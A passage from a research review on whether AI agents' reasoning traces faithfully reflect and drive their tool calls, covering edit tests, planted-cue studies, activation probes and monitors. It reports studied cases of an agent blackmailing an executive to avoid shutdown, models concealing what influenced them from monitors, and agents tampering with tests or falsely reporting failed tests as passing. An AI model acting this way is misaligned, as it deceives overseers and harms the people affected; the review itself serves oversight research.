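Mendi and Bent use the 12.6-percentage-point difference to estimate how much the content matters. This makes sense if the filler replaced the whole trace, as their appendix says, because the difference then shows how far the first half moves the model back toward its original decision. Elsewhere, the paper says that the filler replaced only the missing half. The model would then have had the first half in both conditions, so the difference would not show the first half's effect.

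They also ran one of the controls missing from the study by Esakkiraja and colleagues, a classifier that reads only the prompt. Before the reasoning began, a probe of the model's activations predicted the decision only slightly better than this classifier (AUROCs of 0.664 and 0.631). The probe was no better three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but its AUROC reached 0.976 at the end. The decision may therefore form late, although the final probe could be detecting a conclusion the model has just written. On full conversations instead of short extracts, the activations contained a modest early signal.

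Rewarding a model for passing an uncontrolled test doesn't necessarily make the content of its reasoning matter more. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B with a bonus for correct decisions that changed when they truncated the reasoning. In three training runs, the effect of the content was 6.3 to 11.0 points, no higher than the original 12.6. They suggest that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning trace, not its content.

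### When the model corrects the edit

Truncating the reasoning can make it seem more influential than it is, while inserting an error can make it seem less so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to an inserted error. To apply them to the refund agent, suppose that only one kettle shipped and someone inserts "Two kettles shipped" into the trace.

| Response | What the agent does next |
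|---|---|
| Bypass | It refunds C2 as if the sentence weren't there. |
| Self-correction | It writes "Wait, the record shows one kettle" and refunds C2. |
| Propagation | It concludes that C2 is not a duplicate and declines. |

The first two cases produce the same call, so a researcher who looks only at the call can't tell them apart. But an agent that corrects the error is using its reasoning to reach the right decision.

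Reasoning models often recover when their reasoning is altered. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open-weight models in seven ways and let each model continue eight times. The models usually returned to the correct answer, even after a false mathematical statement. After a passage about slavery appeared in one model's reasoning, the model generated text stating that its problem was about a two-digit number and that it should refocus. But the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models could probably solve them again.

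Self-correction may also explain the results of *Project Ariadne*, which reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. The final answer hardly changed in 76.7% of 30 traces, but the paper reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view. The experiment had no control edit and measured final answers, not tool calls. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, because the rates it gives for science (96%) and general knowledge (92%) would require at least 35 traces in total, not 30.

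### Text that the model wouldn't have written

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning is a useful control, but even this harmless change can alter what the model does. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration, including inserted errors. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with about 7% in the paraphrases and 8% in the reasoning that followed them. The models seem to have picked up the more confident tone and checked their work less. A correct step written by another model could instead prompt a "Wait" before the model accepted it.

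In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edit to a model's reasoning has more effect if the model could have written it. Their experiment is close to editing an agent's thoughts before a tool call. The agent handles a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut the agent down and is having an affair. In some runs, it decides to blackmail him by email. They inserted sentences into its reasoning that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns.

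Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences from the same model's other traces all had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers then had the model generate new sentences at the same point and chose ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. But their familiar style may not be the only reason they worked better, because a generated sentence may contain more than the intended doubt, such as a different plan.

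The handwritten sentences changed the plan in the surrounding text in 64.7% of blackmail cases, almost as often as the model's own sentences did (67.4%). But the handwritten ones hardly changed the final outcome, so the model probably returned to its original plan in many cases, which a test that stops soon after the edit would not detect.

Redundant reasoning can also hide an effect. If the refund agent writes twice that C2 is a duplicate, deleting either sentence may change nothing, although deleting both would. Models also tend to repeat an idea after it is removed, so Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea stayed out of the trace. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the outcome. Removing statements of a plan had a larger effect.

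A supervisor should still pay attention to statements about survival, because a sentence can be a good warning of blackmail without causing it. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of removing such sentences, but not how well they predict blackmail.

### How much the reasoning leaves open

In some systems, even changing the stated action may have little effect. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) changed the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, before the arm moved. Changing "grasp" to "release" altered 18.8% of the short movement sequences, fewer than replacing the reasoning with gibberish did. The rest of the reasoning stayed the same and may still have implied that the robot should grasp the object, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the robot relied on its stated decision.

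Reasoning can also influence a call without determining it. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied agents based on Qwen3-VL-Thinking that answer questions about images and can run Python code, search the web or zoom in. For each reasoning trace, they kept the reasoning before the first tool call fixed, generated 16 calls from it, and had a language model group the calls by purpose. On average, the 16 calls fell into 2.9 to 3.4 groups, depending on the tool. For about 30% of the traces, all 16 calls fell into one group.

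So the same reasoning often led to calls with different purposes, not just different wording. But the average number of groups doesn't show how evenly the calls were divided. Three groups could mean that 14 calls did the same thing and the other two each did something different, or that the calls were split almost equally. The traces also came from failed runs, where the agent may have been less certain than usual.

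How specific the trace is probably matters as well. "Refund C2, $49.99" specifies most of the tool call, while "sort out the duplicate charge" could lead to a refund, another lookup or a message to a colleague. A supervisor who approves the second trace doesn't know which action the agent will take.

If a researcher edits a trace, runs the agent once and gets a different call, the difference may be due to chance. To tell whether the edit changed the call, they need many runs of both the edited trace and the control.

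### Masking the evidence instead

Another kind of test changes the information the agent uses. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, built an agent that estimates how likely a chest X-ray is to show a condition such as a collapsed lung. It can call a tool that returns a score and sometimes marks a region of the image, and it uses the score to update its estimate. In 77 cases where the agent had used the tool's evidence, the researchers masked the region it had relied on and ran the agent again. Its estimates got worse, with the Brier score (the average squared difference between its estimates and the truth) rising from 0.441 to 0.470.

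Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence was causally important to the agent's decisions. But the change is small, and the agent was performing poorly even before the masking, since always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. They also didn't report how masking a random region affected the agent. In tests of the tool alone, masking the region marked by experts lowered its score by 0.133, but masking a random region lowered it by 0.084. Some of the agent's performance loss may therefore come from covering part of the image, whichever part it was. It's also unclear how the agent used the masked region, because the paper describes the evidence score in this configuration as non-visual.

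*CodeV* (2025) used a more informative measure. It hid or replaced the images that an agent's tools returned, then separately counted changes in the reasoning, the next tool call and the final answer. CodeV's own agent often changed its reasoning and its next call, while two other agents barely changed either. Those two apparently made little use of what their tools returned.

Masking evidence tests whether the action depends on the evidence, but not whether the evidence affects the action through the written reasoning. The refund agent might decide directly from the order record and write its reasoning only because the format requires it. Removing C2 from the record would then probably still stop the refund, even though the written reasoning had no effect. Editing the written reasoning while leaving C2 in the record tests whether the reasoning affects the action.

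A researcher could also do the reverse, removing C2 from the record but keeping the trace that calls it a duplicate. If the agent still issued the refund, the trace would be enough to produce the call without the evidence. The agent would then be acting on its reasoning, but refunding a charge that no longer appears in the record.

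## Does the reasoning report what influenced the agent?

Even if editing the refund agent's reasoning changes its tool call, the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the call, such as the customer's threat of a bad review. To look for such omissions, researchers use planted-cue tests, in which they add information that shifts a model's answer and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the influence. Most of these tests use written answers instead of tool calls, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

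### The planted-cue test

The test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used a version in which they asked a model a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, and kept the cases where the cue changed the answer. In their example, a model correctly answers that the Mississippian culture built temple mounds, but switches to B, the Hohokam, when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.

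A judge model then reads the reasoning behind the new answer. The reasoning passes if the answering model writes that Mississippian seems right but that it should respect the professor's choice. The reasoning fails if the answering model merely repeats the professor's opinion, or omits that opinion and writes that the Hohokam built the mounds.

According to Chua and Evans, earlier models such as GPT-3.5 did badly on this test, inventing reasons for the new answer without mentioning the cue. The invented reasons can look like careful work. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8 because it led to 4. Researchers had to analyze the model's internal activity to discover this.

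### What changed with reasoning models

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with models not trained to reason at length. The table shows how often each model acknowledged a cue that had changed its answer.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside the suggested answer | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
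| A long argument for the suggested answer | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The reasoning models did much better, but they still didn't mention most cues other than the professor's opinion. The true rates of mentioning a cue that changed the answer may be slightly higher, because models switched answers in 1 to 5% of cases even without a cue.

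Chua and Evans suggest that the other models learned to leave cues out of their reasoning because developers had rewarded them for reasoning that reads well. When they had GPT-4o act as the reward model, it preferred responses that concealed the cue. This is only indirect evidence, since they didn't have the developers' reward models.

Other tests of reasoning models gave very different rates. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate depends heavily on the cue. The result for helpful hints is a problem for supervisors because a model may not mention a shortcut it relies on while the shortcut works, so they would have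 no warning of what happens when it fails.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

The customer's threat could be in her message or in a note that `look_up_order` returns. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location matters. Their benchmark, FACE-Eval, has 5,100 samples based on 100 scenarios. In 5,000 samples, a cue reveals what the user prefers, for example on a political or ethical question. The other 100 have no cue. The researchers ran 15 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, three times on each sample.

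The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, with the same wording in both places. It was also either explicit, as a short summary of the user's views, or implicit, as material such as emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer them.

In one scenario, a user in Ohio asked which arguments to raise at a town hall about resettling 200 Afghan refugees. A tool returned some of the user's past messages, including one about volunteering with refugees. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning, "We should be balanced", then produced a one-sided case for resettlement. When the past messages suggested the opposite views, it again planned to be neutral, then argued against resettlement. In the first case, the model never mentioned the user's views in its reasoning, although a careful reader might notice that it referred to Cleveland, which appears in the retrieved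 messages but not in the question. When the model received an explicit summary of the user instead, it wrote that the user was progressive and wanted arguments in favour.

### Following a cue without stating the decision

FACE-Eval's standard for disclosure is stricter than a mention of the cue. If the refund agent writes that the customer has threatened a bad review, it has mentioned the threat. It has stated a decision to act on the threat only if it writes something like "I'll refund her to avoid the review." Gema and colleagues use three rates:

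- The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of cued samples in which the answer follows the cue.
- The verbalized commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those cue-following answers in which the reasoning states the decision to follow it.
- The unverbalized adoption rate (UAR) is the share of all cued samples in which the answer follows the cue but the reasoning doesn't state that decision.

The third rate follows from the other two:

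UAR = CFR(1 − VCR)

Suppose two models each follow the cue in half of their runs.

| | CFR | VCR | UAR | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 40 stated decisions, 10 unstated |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 15 stated decisions, 35 unstated |

The two models are equally easy to influence, but a supervisor who relied on stated decisions would miss 10 cases with model A and 35 with model B.

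All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often for implicit cues than for explicit ones.

The differences in unverbalized adoption were smaller, from 0.03 for Gemma 4-E4B to 0.21 for Qwen 3.5-27B, but the rate was again higher for tool results in every model. Both measures are necessary because a model can have a large gap in disclosure but few undisclosed decisions. OLMo 3.1-32B had the largest gap, but it seldom followed cues from tools, so it had few such decisions to disclose. The GPT-OSS models followed cues often and disclosed little.

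VCR also varied with the type of tool result. Qwen 3.5-9B's VCR was 0.87 when the tool returned an explicit profile of the user, but 0.10 when the model had to infer the user's views from emails. When the same material was in the user's message, the model's VCR stayed between 0.83 and 0.97.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Tool results look more structured than ordinary messages, which might make models treat them differently. To test this, Gema and colleagues added tags around some of the summaries in the user's message to make them look like retrieved records. Unverbalized adoption was still clearly higher for tool results in 14 of the 15 models.

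Implicit cues might also be harder to understand. Eleven of the models rated how clearly each cue revealed the user's preference. Explicit cues still had a higher VCR than implicit cues with similar ratings, by an estimated 0.13 to 0.14.

Some answers may also have matched the cue by coincidence. Every scenario has a version for each side, so a model that ignored the cues and always favoured the same side would match them half the time. To reduce this problem, the researchers kept a sample only if the model gave an uncommitted answer to the same question without a cue. But a single answer is a weak check on a model whose answers vary from run to run. The models also seem to have had leanings of their own. With explicit cues in ordinary user messages, all 15 followed egalitarian preferences more often than elitist ones, by 0.35 to 0.69.

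If an answer matches the cue by coincidence, the model has no influence to disclose, but the run still counts as unverbalized adoption. Such matches could also explain part of the gap in VCR between tool results and user messages. Answers matched explicit cues in user messages 58% of the time and implicit cues in tool results 43% of the time. If cues in tool results have less influence, a larger share of the matches there would be coincidences, and VCR would be lower even if the models disclosed the influence of both kinds of cue equally often.

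The rates also depend on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the reasoning without seeing the answer and the answer without seeing the reasoning. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed with it fairly well about whether the reasoning stated the decision (0.751 after correction for chance) and about unverbalized adoption (0.767). GPT-5.6-Luna gave every model a higher VCR but reproduced the main differences, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than the exact rates. However, both judges used the same instructions and knew where the cue had appeared, so they could share a bias.

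### Prompts and reasoning effort

A developer might try telling the model to disclose more. Gema and colleagues tested this with an instruction to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in unverbalized adoption between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four others. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unverbalized adoption rose for user messages. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models improved as a developer would want, with less unverbalized adoption for tool results and no clear increase for user messages.

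Another prompt told the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning. This changed the gap by at most 0.07, and for most models the change wasn't statistically significant.

Some instructions can make models less likely to disclose what influenced them. Gema and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, who told models to focus on the task and set aside background context. In one setting, a monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%, even though the cues still shifted the models' behaviour. A developer could easily write such an instruction into an agent's prompt for unrelated reasons.

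Some models disclosed more of what influenced them when they reasoned at higher effort. For explicit cues in user messages, GPT-OSS-120B's VCR rose from 0.15 at low effort to 0.60 at medium and 0.82 at high, while it followed cues about equally often at all three levels. The longer traces may contain more real disclosure, or they may give the judge more text in which to find a phrase that counts. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, two of the largest models, showed no comparable improvement over their narrower range of settings. At every effort level, the models with adjustable effort disclosed more about user messages than about tool results.

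### What a monitor can still detect

A monitor might detect that an answer follows the user's preference by comparing it with the rest of the conversation, even if the reasoning doesn't state this. To test this, Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from the largest model in each of the eight families and rate how strongly each answer seemed tailored to the user. With the reasoning included, GPT-5.6-Luna's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73, depending on where the cue appeared and how explicit it was.

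Including the reasoning improved the monitor's AUROC very little. When the cue was in the user's message, AUROC rose by 0.019 for explicit cues and 0.010 for implicit ones. When it was in a tool result, the increases were 0.008 and 0.003, neither distinguishable from zero. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, improved somewhat more, by 0.020 to 0.027, including for cues in tool results.

Both monitors did worse where unverbalized adoption was higher. Across 32 combinations of model and cue type, the correlation between unverbalized adoption and AUROC was −0.54 for GPT-5.6-Luna and −0.78 for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that a supervisor can't rely on a monitor to compensate for missing disclosures. It doesn't show that missing disclosures caused the poor detection, because a subtle influence might be harder both for the model to report and for the monitor to spot.

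### When an unmentioned cue works through the reasoning

Reasoning that doesn't mention a cue may still have helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-cue tests misclassify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't report everything that influenced a model, so the reasoning may describe part of the process accurately and leave out the rest.

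Their best evidence comes from combining prompts and traces from different runs. Let *x* be a question, *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, and *c*ₕ the reasoning it writes when the prompt also contains a hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by one trace or the other, and compared the probability *p* of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

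Since the hint is absent from both prompts, it can affect the answer only through the reasoning. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this indirect effect was positive in all three smaller models tested, even though the traces never mentioned the hint. The hint also had a direct effect in many cases, measured by adding it to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning.

For the refund agent, the threat might lead the model to emphasize the two equal charges and skip the question of a second kettle. That reasoning could then cause the refund rather than justify a decision the model had already made. But a supervisor would still approve the refund without knowing about the threat. Omitting a cue therefore doesn't make the whole trace unfaithful, but it does mean that a supervisor can't rely on the trace to reveal improper influences.

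Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of acknowledging it in at least one of 16 traces. They take the increase with more samples to mean that the reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, this chance can't fall with more samples. If each trace had only a 10% chance of acknowledging the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time. More samples made little difference for hints in metadata or black squares, which is better evidence that models treat some cues differently. A supervisor usually sees only the one trace that precedes the call.

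Their judge was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated some of their other analyses using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### Testing the choice of a tool call

FACE-Eval doesn't show how often agents conceal what influenced a tool call, because the researchers wrote the tool call in each transcript and the model only wrote an answer after the result. Models may also disclose more when following a cue requires several steps of reasoning.

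Cues can influence which tool an agent chooses. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use web search for factual questions and Python for mathematics. In one training run, every factual question began with a meaningless source label. When the researchers later added the label to school mathematics problems, the model's search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same either way (83.0% and 84.4%), so checking the answers wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers didn't check whether the model's reasoning mentioned the label.

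*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a detail influenced a model's decision and whether the model disclosed it, using decisions that resemble actions, such as approving a loan. It compared pairs of applications that differed only in that detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other. The model responded to each application only once, so some flips were probably random, and in those cases it had no influence of religion to disclose.

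Suppose two kettles shipped, so the customer is not due a refund. To test the refund agent directly, a researcher would need to run it many times with the threat in the record that `look_up_order` returns, and many times without it. The numbers below are invented.

| Order record | Refunds in 100 runs | Refunds where the reasoning states the decision to follow the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Without the threat | 20 | 0 |
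| With the threat | 60 | 15 |

If we ignore random variation, the threat caused at least 40 refunds, and the agent issued at least 25 of those without stating a decision. FACE-Eval's formula would give an unverbalized adoption rate of 0.45 because it counts all 45 refunds issued without a stated decision, including some that the agent would have issued anyway.

The agent would have to choose its own calls, including whether to look up the order, and the researcher would read its decision directly from the call. A third version of the record should contain a harmless complaint of the same length, to test whether extra text alone makes refunds more likely. The researcher should also repeat the test with different tools and tool descriptions. In *BiasBusters* (2025), the same change to a tool's description could reverse a model's preference between tools in one context and barely affect it in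 another.

The judge shouldn't be shown the call or told whether the record contained the threat. To measure the judge's errors, people should label a sample of the same traces, including some from runs without the threat.

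## Can internal activations warn of a bad action?

If the refund agent's reasoning leaves out the customer's threat, the agent's activations might still contain a warning. A probe could read them after the reasoning ends and before `issue_refund` runs. But the meaning of a high score depends on what the probe has learned to detect.

| What the probe detects | Meaning of a high score at the refund desk |
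|---|---|
| The kind of situation | The customer has made a threat. |
| The coming action | The agent is about to issue a refund. |
| Whether the action is wrong | The agent is about to refund a charge that isn't a duplicate. |

A supervisor needs to know whether the agent's action is wrong. A customer's threat to leave a bad review doesn't show that a refund would be wrong, because the customer may really have paid twice. A probe for tool calls doesn't show whether the refund would be wrong either, because it can at most predict that the agent will issue it.

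A probe that detects only the situation can seem to detect wrong actions if these are common in some situations and rare in others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5, or chance, because all ten runs have the same score.

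The AUROC for all runs together combines two kinds of comparison:

*A*(pooled) = *w* · *A*(within) + (1 − *w*) · *A*(cross)

*A*(within) compares failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. *A*(cross) compares runs that differ in task or model, and *w* is the share of comparisons within the same task and model. In the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, *w* was never above 0.0007. A pooled AUROC of 0.9 is therefore possible with almost any value of *A*(within), which is the measure that matters to someone watching a single run.

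### Three tests of pre-action warnings

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways to detect harmful text or tool calls before a model generates them, and none proved to be a reliable warning.

One method monitored a direction defined by the difference in activations between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and a fine-tuned version of it. Activations along this direction separated the two versions perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but they didn't cross the alarm threshold in any of the 143 contexts that the researchers audited just before the model's turn. They also stayed below the threshold in all 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe response that someone had started for it. The second result is more damaging because the alarm should have gone off in those cases. A lower threshold would produce more alarms, but the perfect score gives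 no reason to expect them in the right cases, because it only shows that the direction distinguishes the two versions of the model.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the last token of such unsafe openings. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for the model's future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

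A probe with such a small gain may still rank cases usefully, because accuracy depends on the cutoff. The failure to transfer is more serious. When the researchers trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, five of the six pairings showed no positive transfer. The probes had probably learned what precedes unsafe text in one area rather than a general sign of it.

The last method used emotion vectors in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where an agent can commit blackmail through a tool call. The emotion readings made sense as descriptions of the text. When the researchers compared two prompts that were identical up to a certain point, the activations before that point didn't differ, because activations can't depend on text the model hasn't reached. A probe therefore can't give a warning before the decisive information arrives. Steering with the emotion vectors also looked less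 specific to emotion once the researchers compared it with steering by vectors for cats, weather, sports and geography.

Similarly, on factual questions, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) reports that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A false answer based on a familiar but misleading association therefore produces activations much like those of a true answer.

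### Program correctness in coding agents

Probes have done better at detecting whether a coding agent's program works. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by agents based on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from two benchmarks. They ran the tests after every edit, then trained probes to predict the state of the program from the model's activations. Probes for whether the program passed all its tests reached an AUROC of 0.83 with Qwen3.6 and 0.73 with Laguna.

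The researchers never used the same task for both training and testing, and probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. Probes for full or partial correctness still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78 when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. Probes could also predict the state of the program after later edits. For Laguna, probes predicting whether the program would pass all tests 25 steps later had an AUROC of about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other.

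These controls don't show that the probes detect correctness itself. The program starts broken in every task, so a probe would beat chance even if it only detected whether the agent had made an edit yet, or whether a recent test report contained "passed". Using different tasks for training and testing doesn't remove the effect of difficulty either, because a probe can learn what hard tasks have in common.

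Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked for this in the same data, using runs from one of the two benchmarks. They trained probes on activations recorded after one, three, five and ten turns to predict whether a run would succeed, then tested how well the probes separated successful from failed runs of the same task. The average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. The Laguna data were enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal. When runs were pooled across tasks, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far beat the best Laguna probe, though it was also at chance within tasks.

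The two studies are compatible because Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the program throughout the run, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from early turns. But the second study suggests that task difficulty explains part of the apparent ability to predict later steps. On one benchmark, the AUROC for Laguna was still about 0.60 at 50 steps ahead, which is consistent with this explanation because a hard task stays hard throughout the run.

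Signals for an individual run can become stronger as the run proceeds. In runs by three older Llama models, the within-task AUROC of a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a simulation based on the Laguna runs, stopping unpromising runs increased the number of solved tasks only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. These thresholds are for reducing wasted computation. A supervisor who wants to prevent a wrong payment might accept a weaker signal, because a needless check does less harm than a wrong payment.

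### Activations that accompany cheating

An agent can also cheat to make a program pass its tests, which a probe for correctness wouldn't reveal. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking by adding ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader, to a text-based household game. They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different mixes of harmless data and reward-hacking examples.

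The activation score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the harmless version of the model from the version trained only on cheating. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) had used such a score on ordinary text and found that it rose with the proportion of cheating examples in the training data. In the game, however, the score poorly predicted which version would cheat most.

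| Version of the model | Average activation score | Steps on which it chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data only | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| Cheating data only | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The paper's headline figure for Mix50 is 45.0%, but that seems to count each of these actions twice. The version with the highest score rarely cheated, while Mix10 had the lowest score and cheated more often than three other versions.

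Wilhelm and Kao then predicted the agent's next action by combining the activation score with the model's uncertainty about its next token (entropy) and with context, such as the previous action, the position in the run and whether a way to cheat was available. For bad actions in general, which included invalid and counterproductive moves, the AUROC rose from 0.565 with the activation score alone to 0.667 with all three combined.

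The paper concludes that activation scores need context, but its results for cheating itself are less clear. The activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.756 for all the signals combined. On the paper's preferred measure, which gives more weight to precision, adding entropy improved the result somewhat, but then adding context removed nearly all of that gain.

About 137 of the 184 acts of cheating also came from Mix50, so a predictor could do well by recognizing that version. The activation score shows some evidence of a signal within Mix50, where it reached an AUROC of 0.834, but that figure is based on 39 positive cases and was the best result from several settings.

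In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a measure of "task badness" without training on cheating. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, some going well and others badly, and used the difference in activations between the two kinds of story as the measure. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

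In runs where Qwen cheated, task badness rose over the ten turns before Qwen first tampered with a test, while it barely changed in the other runs. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. The task was impossible in both groups, so whether the model could solve it doesn't explain this result.

The absolute level was much less useful, because 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which the other runs cheated. Even if an alarm set at that level caught every cheating run, its likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4 (1/0.73). The rise is also easier to find in hindsight, because the researchers lined up the cheating runs at the moment of cheating, which a monitor wouldn't know in advance.

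Steering provides evidence that this direction influences cheating. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced the cheating rate from 97% to 39%, and the agent kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. The natural rise before cheating was only about a tenth of the moderate amount, so it may have a much smaller effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in runs with cheating.

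### Labelling each step with a guarantee

To train a probe that warns about individual steps, researchers need to know which steps were bad. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) scored each step taken by Llama-2-7B agents in two text-based environments, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. The researchers had the agent continue from each step to the end of the task several times, and used the average final score as the step's reward, *r*. A reward near 1 suggests a good step and one near 0 a bad step, but a reward of 0.4 is harder to interpret.

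They used conformal prediction to decide, which compares a new step with a calibration set of steps already sorted into successes and failures. For successes, the calculation is

*p*(success) = (number of successful calibration steps with a reward of *r* or less + 1) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of successful calibration steps. For failures, it counts the failed steps with a reward of *r* or more. Suppose there are 99 steps of each kind and a new step has a reward of 0.2. If 4 of the successes scored that low, *p*(success) is 5/100, or 0.05. If 59 of the failures scored that high, *p*(failure) is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.1, the step is too unusual for a success but ordinary for a failure, so it receives the label "failure". If both values are above the threshold, or both below it, the step gets no label.

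The method guarantees that a successful step has at most a 10% chance of being labeled "failure", and a failed step at most a 10% chance of being labeled "success". This is because a new success is equally likely to take any rank among comparable successes, so it has at most a 10% chance of falling in the lowest tenth. The guarantee holds only if new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps and someone has correctly sorted the calibration steps into successes and failures.

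The guarantee covers only the labels, not the probe, which learns from them and makes its own errors. In ScienceWorld, the probes' accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar tasks and 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones, depending on the step and layer. In ALFWorld, it was 60% to 95%. All the ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test cases at each step. With so few cases, an accuracy of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89%. The tests also presumably left out the ambiguous steps that received no label.

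*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the probe's output, so that the probe gives a prediction only when it is likely enough to be right. That is closer to what a supervisor wants, but this guarantee also fails if new cases differ systematically from the validation cases, as they could when a customer invents a new kind of pressure.

Neither guarantee concerns whether an action is permitted. Kaur and colleagues define a step's success by how well the agent is likely to score at the end. If the refund agent scored points for satisfied customers, an unjustified refund could count as a success.

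### Agreement between repeated runs

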